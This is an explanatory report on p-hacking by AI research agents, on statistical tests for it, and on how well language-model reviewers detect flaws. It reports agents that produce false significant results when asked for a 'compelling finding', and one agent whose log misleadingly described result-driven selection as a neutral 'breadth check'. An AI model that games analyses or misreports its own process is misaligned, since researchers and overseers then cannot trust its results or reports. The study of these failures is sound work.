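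Artificial data might have encouraged this behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-6-Luna on data from three published economics studies. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two studies and invented a treatment for the third, so the true effect was again zero. The agent reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

A reviewer who read an agent's whole report would often have found evidence of the search, because three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests, and the fourth, GPT-6-Luna, corrected 58%. But the corrected p-value appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the significant reports, and a researcher who turned one into a manuscript could easily leave out the rest of the report. The final program wouldn't reveal the search either, because the agent had instructions to save only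 the analysis it had chosen.

### What the reviewers were asked

Gunsilius and colleagues also report that, in a separate experiment, up to 99.5% of an agent's analyses passed methodological review. This figure is not the approval rate for the false findings above.

In that experiment, GPT-6-Luna analysed real data on fast-food restaurants from David Card and Alan Krueger's study of New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage increase. Gunsilius and colleagues asked the agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" among analyses it could justify, and ran it 3,000 times on random subsets of the restaurants. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed 2,983 of the resulting analyses and passed 98.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 then audited those verdicts, which raised the pass rate to 99.5%.

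The reviewers saw the statistical model and null hypothesis that the agent had declared, along with its final code. Gunsilius and colleagues removed the estimates, p-values and code comments to avoid biasing the review. They asked the reviewers only whether the analysis contained a major methodological error that would make it an unreliable answer to the research question.

The reviewers therefore had no list of rejected analyses and weren't asked about selection. The 99.5% shows that an analysis can pass an ordinary check of its methods even when its result influenced the choice of analysis, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss p-hacking. The agent's choices did depend on the results, since it was between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose a given measure of employment, or to include or leave out controls for restaurant chain, when that option gave the most significant result.

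In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse data on four research questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave the agents opposing beliefs, such as pro- or anti-immigration views, but told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach different conclusions from the same data.

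An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). People with PhD-level statistical training reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people to each, and passed 31 (78%) by majority. The reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis and judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. As in the minimum-wage experiment, nobody asked them whether the agent had picked its result from many.

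The AI's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs on any of the questions, so its review did little to help readers choose between conflicting conclusions. The human reviewers disagreed a lot about which analyses were flawed. The AI's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Miao and colleagues call this moderate agreement, based on a statistic designed for cases where most verdicts are the same. But if the AI passed about 86% of these 40 analyses and people passed 78%, random verdicts at those rates would also match about 70% of the time.

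The finding that assigned beliefs influence agents' results may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the result of the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues had used. When they used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna instead, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. Newer models still aren't immune to p-hacking, since GPT-6-Luna found significance in 97 of 99 datasets when asked for something compelling.

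### Flexibility in the conclusion

Authors can also leave the estimates alone and change how they interpret them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents test the same immigration hypothesis. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 10% of runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, that share rose to 90%, although its estimates barely changed.

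A careful agent might decide in advance to call the hypothesis supported only if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the biased prompt worked mostly by getting Claude Code to omit such a rule rather than adopt a weaker one. If the manuscript reports all the estimates, a reviewer could catch this by counting how many support the claim and asking what rule connects them to the conclusion. But the missing rule is another omission, and models may not notice it unprompted.

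### Comparing the paper with its preregistration

A preregistration is usually the most useful extra document for reviewing human-run studies. If it specified six pairs of patients and a two-sided test, a reviewer could see that a paper reporting five pairs and a one-sided test had departed from the plan.

Language models suit this comparison because the two documents often describe the same thing in a different order and in different words. *RegCheck* (2026) presents an open-source tool that uses language models to help researchers, reviewers and editors compare registrations with papers. Users can run it entirely on their own computers, which matters for confidential manuscripts. The developers illustrate it with a hypothetical clinical trial and describe their evaluation as ongoing, so we don't yet know how many undisclosed changes it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

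Even a perfect tool for comparing papers with their preregistrations would miss some undisclosed choices, because many studies have no preregistration and a vague plan ("we will exclude outliers") permits many different analyses. The tool also can't show why authors made an undisclosed change. They may have had a good reason, such as a measuring device that failed.

Preregistration offers less protection when a language model produces the data. A researcher might have a model judge from food diaries whether people ate less after an intervention, reword the prompt until the answer is yes, and only then preregister that prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to running the analysis on the next suitable model released, which they cannot have tried yet.

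Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where the true effect was known to be zero, using 20 models and 11 set-ups. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model about 73% of the time. They counted fairly small shifts as false effects. On the diary task, 3 percentage points was enough, although statistical significance would have required 9. Under the plan, a reviewer can also easily check whether the authors used the model their rule required.

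### Reading the code and logs

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measures most directly how much extra records help. It examines two "AI scientist" systems, which carry out machine-learning research and write the papers, for four problems: choosing favourable test data, leaking test data into training, misusing performance measures, and selectively reporting good results.

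Both systems chose which experiments to report partly based on results on the test data, which is much like p-hacking. They also sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether a system's work contained such flaws. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. If half the cases contained a flaw, these figures would imply the following:

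| Evidence | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | about 45% | about 43% |
| Paper, logs and code | about 78% | about 30% |

The improvement is large, but a false-alarm rate near 30% would still be too high for an editor to act on the model's verdict without checking it. The scores also combine all four problems, so they don't show how well the model detected selective reporting alone. Luo and colleagues say logs helped especially with selective reporting, while code helped more with faulty implementation.

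Code without logs may not help a reviewer much. It shows how the authors calculated the reported result, but the final script can leave out 30 earlier analyses. The reviewers in the minimum-wage experiment had the final code, which contained no record of the earlier analyses.

An agent's log can also mislead a reviewer. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding about immigration and support for government programmes. After its first regression, it described the remaining ones in its log as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But after trying six outcomes, it chose support for unemployment benefits because "it has the clearest negative estimate". A model reviewer that believed the log's description would miss this selection, so it should give more weight to what the agent ran and chose than to how the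 agent described it.

Knowing how many analyses someone tried also isn't enough to determine how much to adjust the p-value. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Its count was arbitrary, ranging from 6 to 194 when it analysed different subsets of the restaurants. Gunsilius and colleagues estimated that the p-value should have been about 0.053.

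Few human researchers could supply logs this complete. They might have old versions of their scripts, but these wouldn't record the choices they made by looking at a graph or talking to a colleague. The 74% accuracy is therefore more relevant to papers by AI agents than to most manuscripts that journals receive today.

### Rerunning the analysis

Repeating the authors' exact analysis on their data can expose mistakes but not how they selected that analysis. Thomas and colleagues point out that a p-hacked result may reproduce perfectly, because the authors chose the analysis for the result it gives.

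A reviewer with the data can instead try reasonable alternative analyses. If the result is significant only with one outlier cutoff and one set of control variables, readers should trust it less. Agents make this affordable, since one of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 per run. The researchers propose an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that many agents try on the same data. When they applied it to results from human research teams studying immigration, 13.5% of the results fell among the most extreme 5% of analyses.

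How unusual a result is doesn't establish whether it was p-hacked. GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the agent had chosen the outcome because its estimate was clear. The m-value also depends on which alternatives the agents try.

Gunsilius and colleagues have a more direct test for agents, because an agent can be reset and run again. They run the code for the agent's chosen analysis on many random subsets of the data and sort the subsets by whether the p-value is at least as small as the original one. Then they restart the agent on subsets from both groups and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, the rate should be about the same in both groups.

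In the minimum-wage experiment, the agent chose its original analysis on 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis looked at least as good as before, and on 7.2% of the others. The correction multiplies the p-value by

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this small) ÷ (overall chance of choosing it)

If there were no effect, a p-value at or below the original 0.0252 would occur 2.52% of the time. The overall chance of choosing the analysis is therefore a weighted average, 0.0252 × 12.6% + 0.9748 × 7.2%, or about 7.3%. That makes λ about 1.72 and the corrected p-value 0.043, which is still below 0.05, although the upper confidence bound is 0.052.

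In the simulated employment trials, this method cut GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. It also missed more real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues added an effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, their method detected it 49% of the time.

An ordinary reviewer probably can't use this method. The false-positive figure required 640 agent runs per dataset, and the reviewer would need the data, the original prompt and the same version of the agent. The method also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results. If a researcher p-hacked by trying ten prompts and submitting the best output, replaying only the last prompt wouldn't reveal it. Nor does the method work for human researchers, who can't repeat an analysis as if they had never seen the data.

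### Asking for a disclosure or alleging p-hacking

A reviewer can write, "Please say whether you measured any other outcomes and how you decided when to stop recruiting." This request is fair to honest authors, who can answer it in a sentence or two. To allege p-hacking, the reviewer needs evidence that the results influenced a choice, such as an unexplained change from the preregistration or a log of rejected analyses.

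Suppose 100 manuscripts lack a full-disclosure statement and 20 of them involved p-hacking. A reviewer could reasonably request the statement for all 100, but would be wrong about 80 if they alleged p-hacking in every one.

Most of the questions come from the rules that Simmons and colleagues proposed for authors. Under these rules, authors should report when they planned to stop collecting data, every variable they collected and every condition they ran. If they excluded observations or adjusted for another variable, they should also give the result without that exclusion or adjustment. A model reviewer could check a manuscript against each rule and ask about any the authors had not followed. The answers depend on the authors' honesty, and Simmons and colleagues accept that their rules won't stop deliberate deception.

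They also advise reviewers to be more tolerant of imperfect results. This matters for model reviewers that write dozens of comments, because authors have a reason to leave out non-significant results if reviewers treat every one as a weakness.

Litvak deleted disclosures that the paper he edited had originally contained. A fair test should therefore credit a reviewer for detecting the omission if it asked for the missing statements, but count any allegation of p-hacking as a false alarm.

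## What can p-values just under 0.05 show, and do models notice them?

A cluster of p-values just under 0.05 can justify asking authors what they left out, but it can't prove that they p-hacked. How suspicious it looks depends on the number of independent results and the power of the studies. A limited search found no experiment that tests whether language models point out such a cluster unprompted.

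### How often a p-value should land there

In the power formula for comparing two groups, the first term, here called δ, is roughly the test statistic that a study gets on average. A result has p < 0.05 if its test statistic is above 1.96, and p < 0.04 if it is above 2.054. Among significant results, the share with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is therefore

share = 1 − Φ(δ − 2.054) / Φ(δ − 1.96)

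A study with 80% power (δ of about 2.80) has an 80% chance of getting p < 0.05 and a 77.3% chance of getting p < 0.04, so it has a 2.7% chance of getting a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. Those p-values therefore make up 3.4% of its significant results (2.7 / 80). With no effect, p-values are spread evenly, so 20% of significant results fall in that range (1 / 5).

| True situation | One significant result is between 0.04 and 0.05 | Three independent significant results all are |
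|---|---|---|
| 80% power | 3.4% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 50% power | 7.5% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 33% power | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| No effect | 20% | 1 in 125 |

When an effect is real, very small p-values should be much more common than p-values just under 0.05. In *P-Curve*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons calculate that studies with 46% power produce about six p-values below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05. At 79% power, they produce about 18.

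### Three results in one paper

Suppose a paper reports three experiments, each with 64 people per group. The results are t(126) = 2.05, p = 0.042; t(126) = 2.03, p = 0.044; and t(126) = 2.00, p = 0.048. Each p-value is correct for its test statistic. If the experiments had 80% power, three significant results would all have p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 in about one paper in 25,000. If there were no effect, three significant results would all fall in that range 200 times as often.

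That doesn't make "no effect" the best explanation. The table starts from three significant results, and if there were no effect, it would take 60 honest studies on average to get them. Few labs could run that many and hide the failures. P-hacking takes much less work to produce three significant results when there is no effect, and researchers who stop as soon as they reach significance often end up just under 0.05.

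To estimate the probability that a cluster of p-values just under 0.05 came from p-hacking, a reviewer would need to know how common p-hacking is. Suppose that in 1% of papers with three significant results, all three were p-hacked, and that 40% of p-hacked results have p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. The other papers are honest and have 50% power. A paper with all three p-values in that range then has a 61% chance of being p-hacked. If only 20% of p-hacked results fall in the range, the chance is 16%. The share of papers that are p-hacked and the share of p-hacked results in this range are both invented here, and nobody knows the real values.

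The calculation also depends on three assumptions:

- **The tests are independent.** If the three p-values came from closely related outcomes measured on the same people, they would tend to land together. With perfectly correlated outcomes and 50% power, the chance would be 7.5% instead of 0.04%.
- **Each study contributes one focal test,** meaning the test of its main hypothesis. A paper with 30 independent significant p-values at 50% power has a 39% chance of containing at least three between 0.04 and 0.05.
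- **The reader didn't pick the paper because it looked odd.** Among 10,000 honest papers with three significant results and 50% power, about four would have this cluster by luck. Someone who went looking for one of those four couldn't then cite the odds of 1 in 2,400 as evidence against its authors.

### P-curve

P-curve is the distribution of significant p-values across a set of independent findings. Simonsohn and colleagues designed it to judge whether selective reporting alone could explain those findings. Real effects should produce more low p-values than high ones (right skew). The curve should be flat if there is no effect, and intense p-hacking should produce more values near 0.05 (left skew).

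To test for right skew, they divide each p-value by 0.05, which gives a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 if there is no effect. In their example, p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 become 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, then gives

χ² = −2 × (ln 0.02 + ln 0.04 + ln 0.8) = 14.71

With six degrees of freedom (two per p-value), the combined p-value is 0.022. The set is significantly right-skewed even though it includes a p-value of 0.04, so one p-value close to 0.05 is no reason to distrust a paper whose other results are strong.

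The test for left skew does the same with 1 minus each of those numbers. For the three experiments above, these are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04, which give χ² = 14.34 and p = 0.026. P-curve can therefore give a significant result for a single paper with only three p-values, but a small change in one of them can change the result a lot. The test would give p = 0.051 if the largest p-value were 0.045 instead of 0.048, and p = 0.002 if it were 0.0499.

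Simonsohn and colleagues also describe a simpler test that counts how many p-values are above 0.025 and so isn't sensitive to extreme values. It needs at least five results to reach significance, because even three out of three above 0.025 would happen by chance 12.5% of the time (0.5³).

Another version tests whether the curve is flatter than studies with 33% power would produce. For the three experiments, it gives p of about 0.005. This result is probably more useful to an editor than the left-skew result, because it means the paper provides little evidence for its effect, whatever the authors did.

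Statisticians disagree about how reliable these tests are. *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, by Morey and Davis-Stober, criticises their extreme sensitivity, among other properties. Simonsohn replied on the blog Data Colada in September 2025 and claimed in the title that p-curve works in practice.

### The test for excess significance

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007) proposed the test for excess significance in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*. It compares the number of significant studies in a literature with the number expected, instead of looking at where the p-values fall. The psychologist Greg Francis has applied it to single papers. He argues in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* that even experiments on real effects should sometimes give non-significant results, so a paper can report too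 many significant ones to be believable.

Simonsohn (2014) gives the example, in *P-curve vs. Excessive Significance Test*, of a paper with five significant studies, each with 50% power. The probability that all five would be significant is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so someone applying the excessive significance test would conclude that the authors left out at least one failed study.

For the three experiments above, the power calculated from the observed effects is 53%, 52% and 51%. Multiplying these gives 14%. Francis's cutoff is 10%, so he wouldn't flag the paper. A fourth experiment with a similar result would lower the product to about 7%.

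This calculation relies on observed power, which is just the p-value on a different scale. Schimmack warns in *Power Failure* (2026) that the test depends on estimating power accurately. Overestimating power can hide bias, and underestimating it can suggest bias where there is none. With three studies, the estimate could easily be wrong in either direction.

### The dispute over published p-values

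Several teams have looked for a surplus of p-values just below 0.05 across thousands of papers. Masicampo and Lalande (2012), in *A peculiar prevalence of p values just below .05*, collected 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from 12 issues of each of three leading psychology journals. They fitted a smooth curve to the values and found the biggest departure from it between 0.045 and 0.050, where there were about 99 more p-values than the curve predicted. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis collected the values from one journal again and found the same pattern.

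Lakens (2014), in *What p-hacking really looks like*, reanalysed their data and disagreed with their interpretation. His main objection, as he later summarised it, is that their curve ignores publication bias. Journals reject many non-significant results, so too few p-values above 0.05 are published. A smooth curve fitted to both sides of 0.05 will then be too low just below it, making an ordinary number of p-values there look like a surplus.

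Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, avoided this problem by using only significant results. They extracted p-values from open-access papers by computer and compared how many fell between 0.04 and 0.045 with how many fell between 0.045 and 0.05. Without p-hacking, the second group should be no larger than the first, but it was larger in medicine and several other fields. They concluded that p-hacking is widespread, though probably too weak to change many scientific conclusions.

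Head et al. (2015) left p-values of exactly 0.045 and 0.05 out of their comparison. Hartgerink (2017), in *Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)*, points out that authors often round to two decimals, which creates spikes at 0.04 and 0.05. When he compared narrow ranges that included those spikes, the surplus of p-values just under 0.05 disappeared. Including the spikes can also bias the comparison, because authors may prefer to write "p < 0.05" when a result is very close to 0.05, which would shrink the spike there.

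Recalculating p-values from test statistics avoids the rounding problem. Hartgerink, van Aert and colleagues (2016, *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology*) recalculated them for about 256,000 results that statcheck had extracted from eight journals. They found a surplus just under 0.05 in the exact p-values reported in the articles, but not in the recalculated ones.

| Data | P-values in the lower range | P-values in the range next to 0.05 | Share next to 0.05 |
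|---|---|---|---|
| Head and colleagues, medicine and health | 1,477 | 1,785 | 54.7% |
| Hartgerink, same source, all fields, with rounded values | 26,047 | 18,664 | 41.7% |
| Hartgerink and colleagues, exact p-values as printed | 2,218 | 2,682 | 54.7% |
| Hartgerink and colleagues, recalculated | 1,404 | 1,404 | 50.0% |

The recalculated p-values seem the most trustworthy, and they give little support for a general surplus just under 0.05 in psychology. The exception was results originally reported with an exact p-value, for which the recalculated values showed a surplus in the narrowest range but not in wider ones.

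The same study found that 67% of results printed as "p = 0.05" were above 0.05 when recalculated. Much of this is rounding, but about 14% were above 0.055, too high for rounding to explain. A reviewer should recalculate the p-values in a cluster before drawing conclusions from it, because some clusters may come from misreported numbers, which is a different flaw and easier to prove.

Low power can also produce results that look like p-hacking. In *On the challenges of drawing conclusions from p-values just below 0.05*, Lakens (2015) responds to a claim that such p-values had surged since 1990. He shows that a fall in average power from 55% to 42% would produce much the same trend. The chance of a p-value between 0.041 and 0.049 barely changes, from 3.4% to 3.3%, but the chance of one below 0.01 falls from about 30% to 20%. Values near 0.05 therefore make up a larger share of significant results,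 even if no one p-hacks.

### P-hacking that leaves no cluster

The absence of a surplus of p-values just below 0.05 doesn't rule out p-hacking. Hartgerink and colleagues simulated researchers who tested 24 people per group and added more, up to three times, if the result wasn't significant. This produced a surplus just below 0.05 when the true effect was zero or small (d = 0.2), but not when it was d = 0.5. Researchers who run many analyses and report the smallest p-value can also get values far below 0.05.

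Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves that some forms of p-hacking can't be detected from the distribution of p-values, and adds that standard tests may miss some of the detectable ones. His own test rejects the hypothesis of honest reporting in a set of economics articles more often than seven existing tests do. But a single paper with three or four results has too few p-values to show much of a distribution, and comparing neighbouring ranges takes far more. In an example from Hartgerink and colleagues, the difference between 60 p-values in the upper range and 40 in the lower one is significant at p = 0.028.

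### Objections to judging single papers

Simonsohn calls the inference from the excess-significance test pointless because nobody publishes every null finding, so the answer is known in advance. In his example, 36 labs repeated a well-known experiment on risky choices, and 31 got a significant result. When he ran the test on those 31 alone, it correctly detected that some results were missing (p = 0.03). But the effect is real, and p-curve indicated this from the same 31 studies. Etz (2014), in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, also sees little value in confirming bias in journals already known to favour positive results.

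These are good reasons not to dismiss a finding because of the test. They are less persuasive for peer review, because a referee who suspects a missing experiment can ask about it and the authors can add it before publication.

Simonsohn's *It Does Not Follow* accuses Francis of faulty logic and of cherry-picking the papers he criticised. Francis later examined *Psychological Science* articles from 2009 to 2012 that had four or more experiments, and claimed that 82% could not be trusted. Checking every eligible article in a journal avoids cherry-picking, and a journal could also avoid it by checking every submission.

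Someone still has to decide which results to include in the analysis. In *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*, van Boxtel and Koch (2016) argue that Francis wrongly flagged their article because he included inappropriate experiments and tests. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their point is sound. A language model that extracts p-values automatically would have to make the same choices, and it could easily mistake a manipulation check for a main result.

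Morey makes the more technical objection that the test's inventors never stated the assumptions behind the expected number of failures. One of these assumptions is about how authors decide when to stop running studies. A lab that planned exactly three experiments would produce a different pattern of results from one that kept going until an experiment failed, and a lab may not report which it did. Morey (2015), in *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis*, demonstrated his objections with simulations run on terms that Francis had accepted.

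Hartgerink nevertheless concludes that any attempt to detect p-hacking should examine one paper at a time, after careful scrutiny of which results to include. I think this approach can justify asking the authors about p-hacking, but not accusing them of it.

### What models have done so far

The closest test of whether models notice p-values just under 0.05 is a task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents. The agent plays the first author of a paper whose supervisor wants to report one significant experiment (p = 0.031) and suppress the other 11. The agent has to score the instruction and reply to the supervisor.

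The task doesn't require the agent to notice anything, because the agent is told that the supervisor wants to hide 11 experiments and that correcting for 12 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0042. An agent could do well on this task and still read three p-values of 0.042, 0.044 and 0.048 without comment.

Some planted-error benchmarks include misdescribed p-values, such as a sentence that calls p = 0.20 strong evidence. Results on these errors don't show whether models notice a cluster of p-values just under 0.05 either, because each error is contained in one sentence. Every sentence in a cluster is correct, so the reviewer has to compare results from different parts of the paper to notice it.

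### Planting a cluster

To plant a cluster fairly, a tester has to change the p-values and their test statistics together. Suppose one of a paper's three experiments has 64 people per group and reports d = 0.5, t(126) = 2.83, p = 0.005. The tester could change this to d = 0.36, t(126) = 2.03, p = 0.044, then adjust the rest of the paper to match. The new confidence interval for d would run from about 0.01 to 0.71. After similar changes to the other two experiments, a program like statcheck should find nothing wrong.

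Each altered paper needs a control with the same sample sizes but only one p-value just under 0.05, for example 0.001, 0.012 and 0.044. A reviewer that objects to the 0.044 in both versions is reacting to any result near 0.05, so its comment on the altered paper shouldn't count as noticing the cluster. Another control could keep all three p-values but take them from related outcomes in one experiment, where a cluster is much weaker evidence of a problem.

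Testers could also vary how many p-values in a manuscript fall just under 0.05. Two between 0.04 and 0.05 are weak evidence, since at 50% power two significant results would both fall in that range in about 1 of 180 papers. Five significant results would all fall there in about 1 of 430,000. A reviewer that weighs this evidence correctly should flag the pattern more often as the number of such p-values grows.

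To earn credit, a comment should include the p-values, an explanation of why they are surprising together, and a question about whether the authors ran other studies or analyses. A general complaint about small samples shouldn't count, because the control has the same samples. An allegation of p-hacking shouldn't count either, because the tester made up the numbers.

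## Does telling the model what to look for help, and what does it cost in false alarms?

Naming a flaw in the prompt usually raises the detection rate. The gains in the studies below range from under 1 percentage point to more than 50. Part of the gain comes from checks the model would otherwise have skipped, and part probably comes from flagging problems more readily, which also produces more false alarms. No published study appears to have compared neutral and directed prompts on underpowered designs, undisclosed flexibility or clusters of p-values, so the evidence comes from studies of wrong numbers, contradictions and statistical errors in general.

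### A lower threshold for complaint

Suppose an editor has 100 manuscripts, 20 of which have samples too small for their claims. With a neutral prompt, which names no particular flaw, a model reviewer reports the problem in 30% of the flawed papers and 5% of the sound ones. With a directed prompt, which tells it to check the sample size, it reports the problem in 80% of the flawed papers and 40% of the sound ones.

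| | Neutral prompt | Directed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged (of 20) | 6 | 16 |
| Sound papers flagged (of 80) | 4 | 32 |
| Precision | 60% | 33% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Threshold (c) | 1.08 | −0.29 |

The detection rate has more than doubled, but the reviewer is no better at telling flawed papers from sound ones. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates these two things. It assumes that each paper gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw, and that the reviewer complains whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between flawed and sound papers on that scale. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means a reviewer that complains more readily. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

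d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z is the inverse of Φ in the power formula. For example, z(0.80) is 0.84 because 80% of a standard normal distribution lies below 0.84. The neutral prompt gives d′ = −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12, and the directed prompt gives 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. The formulas assume the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for flawed and sound papers.

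Real models can differ in threshold alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues describe two that were about equally accurate at deciding when to use a software tool (65% and 64%, averaged over cases where they should and shouldn't use it), but one rarely used it and the other used it on most examples. The researchers also trained models to copy versions of themselves with altered internal activity, which moved the threshold without significantly changing d′.

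Telling the model what to look for may change both its threshold for reporting a flaw and its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell real flaws from sound work. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, moves only the threshold, and found that it also changes discrimination. The effect of a directed prompt therefore has to be measured, using both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

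Rewording a prompt can change the detection rate even when it gives the model no new information. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) compared asking models to detect errors in a response with asking them to evaluate whether it was valid, using the same definition of an error. Across 12 models and three tasks, asking for errors gave 16.9% higher recall on average, though the effect varied widely and was very small for the strong models of the time. Precision showed no consistent trend, so higher recall did not always mean that a larger share of the reported errors were false alarms.

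In the invented example, the model finds 10 more flawed papers with the directed prompt but wrongly flags 28 more sound ones, or 2.8 false alarms for each extra flawed paper it finds. Whether that is worth it depends on how hard a false alarm is to dismiss. An editor can settle a complaint about a p-value in seconds by recalculating it, but only the authors can answer a complaint about unreported outcomes.

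False alarms accumulate across checks, as they do across pooled models. If each of the four flaws has its own directed check and the checks err independently, a 40% false-alarm rate per check would mean that about 87% of papers with none of the flaws receive at least one false complaint. At a 5% rate per check, that share would be 19%.

### One sentence about cross-checking

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026. Two freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts with a neutral prompt and again with a one-sentence instruction to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and descriptions of figures with the figures.

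The cross-checking instruction raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models improved, with or without the figures. With only the text, Qwen's detection rate rose from 11% to 22% and Pixtral's from 18% to 25%. Even with an instruction that described most of the errors fairly well, the models missed 78% of them. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and some newer ones find far more errors with no special instruction.

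Alharbi created the p-value errors by adding "(p = 0.08)" to claims of a significant improvement. With the neutral prompt and text alone, Pixtral caught 67% of these errors and Qwen caught 28%. With figures included, Pixtral caught 71% and Qwen caught 17%. This was by far the easiest category for Pixtral, which caught 36% of the contradictory numbers in the text-only condition.

A reviewer can spot this kind of error by reading one sentence and knowing the 0.05 convention. It doesn't have to recalculate anything or compare distant passages, so the 67% is weak evidence of how well models detect p-values that don't match their test statistics. The study also doesn't show that directing a model helps with p-values, because the instruction didn't mention them and the published breakdown by type of error covers only the neutral prompt.

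The bigger gap is that Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate for either prompt, and the models reviewed the original manuscripts only with the neutral one. A slightly lower threshold for reporting flaws could explain the whole improvement. The rise from 12.1% to 22.2% is a shift of about 0.4 on the z scale, so if the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 11%, d′ would be unchanged. These models clearly could invent things, since half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had never received.

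### Direct questions, reference papers and statistical terms

Zheng, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Diagnostic efficacy of Kimi and DeepSeek in detecting statistical results errors*, measured false alarms. They took 21 biomedical papers with errors in their statistical results and 21 without, and asked the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek to tell them apart. In some prompts they asked directly, in others they gave the model one or two reference papers, and in others they used specialist statistical terms. When they used statistical terms, they had the model review either the full text or one table at a time.

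DeepSeek did best in its "deep thinking" mode. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which narrow the count for the prompt with two reference papers only to a small range.

| Prompt | Flawed papers flagged (of 21) | Sound papers flagged (of 21) | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Two reference papers | 17 to 19 | 0 to 2 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
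| Statistical terms, one table at a time | 21 | 6 | 2.5 |

(The d′ values use a standard correction that adds half a paper to each count, because a detection rate of 100% would otherwise make d′ infinite.)

Both kinds of help seem to have improved the model's ability to tell flawed papers from sound ones, as well as its detection rate. They seem to differ mostly in how readily the model flags a paper. The table-by-table prompt caught every flawed paper but wrongly flagged 6 of the 21 sound ones, while giving the model reference papers led to fewer detections and fewer false alarms. If 20% of submissions had such errors, 47% of the flags from the table-by-table prompt would be correct, compared with 71% for the direct question, but the direct question would miss half the flawed papers.

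Zheng and colleagues recommend using the reference papers for a first screen and the table-by-table prompt for a closer look at the papers it flags, with a person checking the output. This is sensible because the table-by-table prompt, which raises more false alarms, is then run on fewer sound papers, though it is also never run on flawed papers that the first screen misses.

The samples are small, so the table-by-table prompt's false-alarm rate of 29% has a wide 95% interval, from 14% to 50%. Zheng and colleagues also chose the papers for convenience and used the same 42 papers to pick the best of ten combinations of model and prompt, which tends to overstate how well that combination performs. An editor also needs to know which number is wrong, which is harder to determine than whether a paper contains an error.

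The rule-based prompt in the earlier study of chi-squared tests was also a directed prompt. DeepSeek caught 15 of 17 wrong p-values with it, but that figure doesn't show how much the rules helped.

### Short and long checklists

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* has the most informative comparison of prompts. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. The errors were numerical, mathematical, in citations, or more general, such as a method that doesn't match the results. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies with up to four errors each.

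The neutral prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report. The longest prompt had 5,946 words of instructions on what to check and how. A third prompt, of 471 words, only listed the kinds of problem to look for, with a brief example of each, so it is the closest test of whether simply naming a flaw helps.

In the table, the first figure is the percentage of planted errors the model caught. The figure in brackets is the percentage of its complaints about the clean copies that were false.

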